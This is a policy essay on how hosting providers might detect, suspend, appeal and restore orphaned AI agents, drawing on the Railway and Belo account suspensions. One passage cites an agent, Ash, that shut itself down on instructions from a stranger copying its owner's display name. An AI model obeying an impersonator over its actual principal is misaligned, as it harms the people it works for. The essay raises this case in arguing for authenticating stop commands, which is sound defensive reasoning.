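### The Railway outage

Railway hosts websites, programs and databases for about three million users, partly on its own machines and partly on AWS and Google Cloud. On 19 May 2026, Google suspended Railway's main account. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Railway's own account of the event, calls the suspension incorrect and describes it as an automated action that hit many Google accounts at once, with no warning to individual customers.

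Railway's monitoring raised an alarm at 22:10 UTC. Engineers identified the cause at 22:19, filed an urgent request with Google at 22:22 and contacted their account manager there. Google restored access to the account at 22:29, but every virtual machine was still stopped and the disks were inaccessible.

At first, customers' programs on AWS and on Railway's own machines worked normally. Requests to a site that Railway hosts go first to an edge proxy, a machine that looks up which server holds the site. The proxies keep a temporary copy of the directory of servers and refresh it from a central system, which ran only on Google Cloud. Once the copies expired, the proxies could not find any server, and visitors got errors from every Railway site in every region, including sites on working machines outside Google's control.

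Lifting the suspension restored Railway's access to its Google machines but did not turn them back on. The last disks came back at 23:54, and the network and the machines followed at about 01:30. Railway then had to restart the systems that build and launch its customers' programs, and it released the backlog of jobs gradually to avoid overloading them. GitHub, the code-storage site that many users sign in through, began refusing some of Railway's requests because too many arrived at once. Railway also lost its record of which users had accepted its terms and had to ask them again. Meanwhile, users could not retrieve their database backups, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage*.

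Railway's times are not quite consistent. Khanduri and De Arkland date the suspension to 22:20, ten minutes after the first alarm and a minute after the engineers found the cause. They say the copied directories began to expire at 22:35, but also that the network kept running for an hour. They count about eight hours of outage, ending at 06:14, but Railway did not close the incident until 07:58. By any of these times, access returned within twenty minutes, while the service took most of the night to recover.

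InfoQ found no public statement from Google about the reason for the suspension. TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026) comes closest to an explanation. It reports that Google had detected a surge of abuse across many accounts, mainly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users. Railway says it got no warning. If some of Railway's users had been mining, Google might have attributed the activity to Railway, but neither company has said so.

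### Belo's sixty accounts

A month earlier, on 18 April, Anthropic cut off more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, a Latin American company that offers money transfers and prepaid cards. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* reproduces the notice. Anthropic wrote that its automated systems had detected many signals of policy violations and that its team had reviewed them, but it did not name the policy. Pato Molina, Belo's chief technology officer, complained publicly that he could appeal only through an online form.

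Anthropic restored the accounts more than 15 hours after Molina's first post. In an email described by the Indian newspaper Mint, the company apologised for the inconvenience and said it had investigated the appeal. The phrase "false positive" came from Molina.

Anthropic provided Belo's AI model, so the suspension cut staff off from that tool, their conversation histories and the connections they had built to other software. It did not shut down Belo's servers, which Anthropic did not host.

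Human review did not prevent this mistake. A reviewer who looks only at the signals that triggered an automatic test is quite likely to repeat its error, so reviewers need new evidence, such as a conversation with the customer.

### Why most flags would be wrong

A test for orphaned agents would make many more mistakes than its accuracy suggests, because orphans are probably rare. In an invented example, a host has 100,000 accounts that no person has signed in to for months, and 500 of them are orphans. Its test catches 90% of the orphans and wrongly flags 5% of the other accounts. That would be a good test by most standards, but it would flag 4,975 accounts that are not orphans along with 450 that are.

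- Orphans the test flags: 90% of 500 = 450.
- Accounts it flags by mistake: 5% of 99,500 = 4,975.
- Share of flags that are right: 450 ÷ (450 + 4,975) = about 8%.

If the host suspended every flagged account at once, it would cut off eleven customers for each orphan it stopped and still miss 50 orphans. For at least half the flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag at most 450 of the 99,500 accounts that still have a customer, or less than 0.5 per cent.

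Signals that an account's owner is absent can be wrong. In November 2026, Google suspended the personal account of a Railway support engineer, who appeared to lose his email and files until Google restored them within hours. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Google Account Suspensions a 'Four-Alarm Fire'* (2026) reports that the engineer and a member of Google's AI staff both attributed the suspension to a long period of inactivity followed by sudden use. An owner returning to a neglected server would show much the same pattern.

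A flag is still useful as a reason to ask the customer. Suppose the host contacts all 5,425 flagged customers and 95% of those who still exist reply. That leaves about 249 silent customers and the 450 orphans, so the share of correct flags rises to 450 ÷ 699, or about 64%. The improvement depends on most people answering and on no agent answering for them.

### Notice and waiting

The first step is therefore to send notice by several routes. Google does something like this when a person asks for access to a project whose owners have disappeared. According to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, support staff must write to every registered owner at their primary, secondary and alternate email addresses. They wait at least 72 hours for a reply to each attempt, up to a week in total, before treating the project as orphaned. If an owner replies and refuses, staff can't grant access.

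The coffee-parts agent could answer those emails itself, so at least one notice should reach a person another way, such as by phone or by a letter to the billing address. Google lets customers name contacts specifically for suspension notices, which would help if one of them worked outside the firm.

Each notice should state what the host has observed, what it will do and on what date, and how to object. Objecting should be easy for a person, because a customer who must first find an old password may not find it before the server is shut off.

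How long the host should wait depends on the harm the agent could do in the meantime. Suppose the coffee-parts agent orders $500 of stock a week that nobody will pay for, and a mistaken halt would cost a living business $1,500 in lost sales. Before any notice, stopping one orphan a week earlier would save suppliers $500 but cost eleven living businesses a total of $16,500. After the notices, the 249 remaining mistakes would cost about $373,500, or $830 for each of the 450 orphans. An orphan would do that much damage in less than two weeks, so a halt is worthwhile if the orphans would otherwise run longer than that.

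The waiting periods in the table are illustrations, and a host would have to adjust them as it learned how often it was wrong.

| What the agent is doing | First step | Wait before a full halt |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting a hobbyist's photographs | Notice only | 60 days, if the host halts it at all |
| Ordering stock on credit | Notice, and a block on new orders | 7 days |
| Sending invoices that look false | Notice, and a block on outgoing email | 24 hours |
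| Attacking a hospital's computers | Full halt | None, with notice afterwards |

A partial block does less harm if the host is wrong. Unlike a managed service, the host of a plain server can't block only orders, but it could bar the account from starting new machines. In Railway's case, that would have left millions of people's programs running while Google phoned the company. It would also have left any mining programs running, so Google would have had to decide whether a few more hours of mining mattered more than the outage.

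Railway's size is a separate reason for caution. Suspending the coffee-parts account harms one small firm and its correspondents, but many other businesses depended on Railway's account. An automatic system should not be able to suspend an account like that without a named employee's approval.

### Preserving data, giving reasons and reviewing the decision

Before a full halt, the host should take a snapshot, including the machine's memory if possible. Customers also need access to their data while they dispute the suspension. Railway's customers had backups that they could not reach for most of the night, and for 15 hours Belo's staff did not know whether their conversation histories still existed. A host could let a verified customer download the disk while the server stayed off. It might have to withhold some files, such as other people's stolen passwords.

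The customer should also get a specific reason. In a forum post titled *Railway Needs a Real RCA, Not a Policy Reminder* (RCA means root cause analysis), a Railway customer asked whether the trouble had been billing, abuse, account verification or something else. Belo had a similar problem, because a firm that doesn't know which rule it is accused of breaking can't show that it complied. A host will sometimes have to withhold a detail that would help a criminal avoid detection. This rarely applies to a suspected orphan, where the reason may simply be that nobody has answered three letters and a company register lists the customer as dissolved.

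A host should not publish individual reasons of that kind, since they may concern a death or a failed business. It should publish how many agents it suspended as orphans, how many customers objected, how many suspensions it reversed and how long the reversals took. Outsiders could then calculate a real figure to replace the invented 8%.

Appeals go mostly to the company that made the decision. Google asks a suspended customer what caused the issue, what they have done to fix it, whether they acted on purpose and whether someone had broken into the project. These are reasonable questions to ask a customer who has been hacked, but a customer suspended by mistake will find them hard to answer. The appeal also requires signing in as the project's owner, which a dead owner's executor usually can't do. In a 2024 FAQ, Google promised a reply within two business days, but its current instructions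 give no time limit.

Quick reversals seem to depend partly on whom the customer can reach. Railway had an account manager, Molina had an audience on X, and Boudih's case progressed after an AWS employee took it up. A locked-out hobbyist may have none of these. Hosts could jointly pay for an independent reviewer to hear that person's appeal if the host refused it or didn't answer within two days. The reviewer could check that the account has a living customer without reading the agent's files. The review in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would not help, because it covers government orders to model companies.

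Outside review would cost money, and small hosts would have some reason to complain. They could limit the cost by sending the reviewer only disputed cases. Most suspensions of orphaned agents would go undisputed, since nobody is left to object. A host therefore can't treat the absence of appeals as proof that its decisions were right. Some customers who don't appeal will be in hospital, so a reviewer should also check a sample of uncontested suspensions.

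### Restarting in order, and deleting last

After a host accepts that a suspension was mistaken, it has to do more than lift the block. Google Cloud warns customers that they may have to restart services by hand after a billing suspension. *Google Suspended SSLMate's Cloud Account Again*, a first-hand account from a company that deals in website security certificates, describes a restoration that was incomplete and brief. After several emails and a check of a phone number, the writer could sign in again, but two projects were still suspended, including one that customers' connections depended on. The next day, Google sent an automated email announcing that it had restricted access again. A host that clears an account by hand should record that where its automatic systems will check, so that the same signal doesn't trigger a second suspension.

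Restoring everything at once can cause a second failure. In June 2025, a software fault brought down much of Google Cloud. As Google's systems restarted, they sent so many requests at once that they overloaded the equipment they relied on, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. Google needed another two hours and forty minutes to slow the traffic and move some of it elsewhere.

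A single agent has its own version of this problem. Suppose the coffee-parts firm was still trading, the host paused its agent by mistake on 1 March, and a partner proved this on 15 March. If the server simply came back on, the agent would find two weeks of email and might order parts for customers who had already bought them elsewhere. It would be safer to restart in this order:

1. The partner gets a copy of the disk and reads what the agent was doing on 1 March.
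2. The partner checks with the bank and suppliers which payments and orders went through.
3. The agent starts again, but drafts replies without sending them.
4. The partner approves or deletes the drafts.
5. The agent gets back its permission to send email, and then its permission to order.

This would take a small company an afternoon. A company with hundreds of agents would need longer and should begin with the systems the others depend on, as Railway had to restore disks and networks first.

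Perez finds the same idea in how Anthropic restored the two models it had withdrawn in June 2026 after the US government's order. The order was prompted by a method of getting around Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic restored access in stages and finished on 1 July, after training a filter to block that method. Perez observes that current laws about stopping AI almost entirely neglect this step.

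Deletion should come last because it is the only step the host can't reverse. Google marks a suspended project for deletion after nine months and fully deletes it about 30 days later, although it removes some stored files much sooner. AWS allows much less time for unpaid accounts. But Google marks a project with no owner for deletion immediately unless it qualifies for an exception, such as having a linked billing account or recent activity in its logs. The coffee-parts project would qualify as long as the agent kept working. A dead hobbyist's idle project might not, and its photographs could be deleted before the family found the will.

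Even a careful host can delete the wrong thing. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how the 615,000 members of UniSuper, a retirement fund, lost access to their accounts in spring 2024. Backups that UniSuper held with another provider helped it recover. Before deleting a suspected orphan, a host could send a final copy to any named contact, and it should never delete anything while an appeal is open.

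### Who can give a stop command

Anyone who can stop an agent by impersonating someone else can harm the customer running it. For example, a competitor could send the host a forged certificate of the customer's dissolution in the week before Christmas. Agents can also be deceived directly. Perez cites the laboratory agent Ash, which shut itself down for a stranger who had copied its owner's display name, as evidence that stop commands need reliable authentication.

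He contrasts this with an escalator, which anyone may stop because everybody there can see the danger. Even so, an emergency stop can knock riders over, and London fines people who use one without reasonable cause. A company's dissolution is not visible in this way, so the host has to check the report before it acts.

The arrangement California adopted for its refineries after a 2012 fire would work better here. Any employee may recommend a shutdown, but the qualified operator in charge orders it. Under the same arrangement, anybody could report an orphaned agent, but only the host's trained staff could stop it. They would confirm the report by calling the person back on a number they already had or had found without relying on the message.

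The proof required should become stricter as the consequences grow. A callback might be enough for a seven-day pause, which the host can undo. Handing over the disk should require court documents or evidence that only somebody close to the account would have. Google asks for details such as the latest amount billed and the names of previous owners, and does not accept confirmation from its own account managers. It also lets a billing account's administrator cut off a project's funding without access to the project, so an accountant in that role could stop charges without seeing the customers' letters.

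The host must also protect its suspension system from intruders. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. An intruder who got into a host's suspension system could halt thousands of agents, or secretly exempt one from every halt. Requiring two employees to approve each large suspension, and keeping a record that neither can alter, would make both attacks harder.

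### When notice may follow the halt

All of these checks take time, and some harm can't wait. For example, riders shouldn't have to give notice before stopping an escalator that has trapped someone. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston for more than twenty minutes while riders walked past, until a transit worker stopped it. He died ten days later. In July, after a campaign telling people to use the stop button, the same escalator trapped a second rider, and somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

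A host is in the same position when a hospital reports that a server is attacking its computers. The host can compare the hospital's logs with its own record of the addresses the server has contacted in minutes, so it doesn't have to establish who sent the report. It also doesn't need to know whether the agent is orphaned, because a customer whose server had been taken over by an intruder would want it off too. The poor odds in the false-alarm calculation don't apply here, since the host is acting on evidence of an attack rather than guessing who is missing.

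A host should halt an agent before giving notice only if the harm is happening or about to happen, the host's own records support the report, the damage would be serious or hard to undo, and no partial block would contain it. The coffee-parts agent's surplus seals would not justify this, because a supplier can take most of them back. A run of false invoices might justify it if people were paying them and the host could not reach the mailbox company.

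The host should then try to reach the customer within the hour and send the evidence to the outside reviewer within a day or two. Perez describes a comparable power in American environmental law. The regulator can issue its own emergency order when going to court is impracticable, but the order lasts at most sixty days. A similar limit would protect a customer who objects, since the host would have to justify the halt or restore the service. If nobody objects, the server should stay off, because an automatic restart would set an unsupervised agent running again. The reviewer should decide how long the host keeps the disk.
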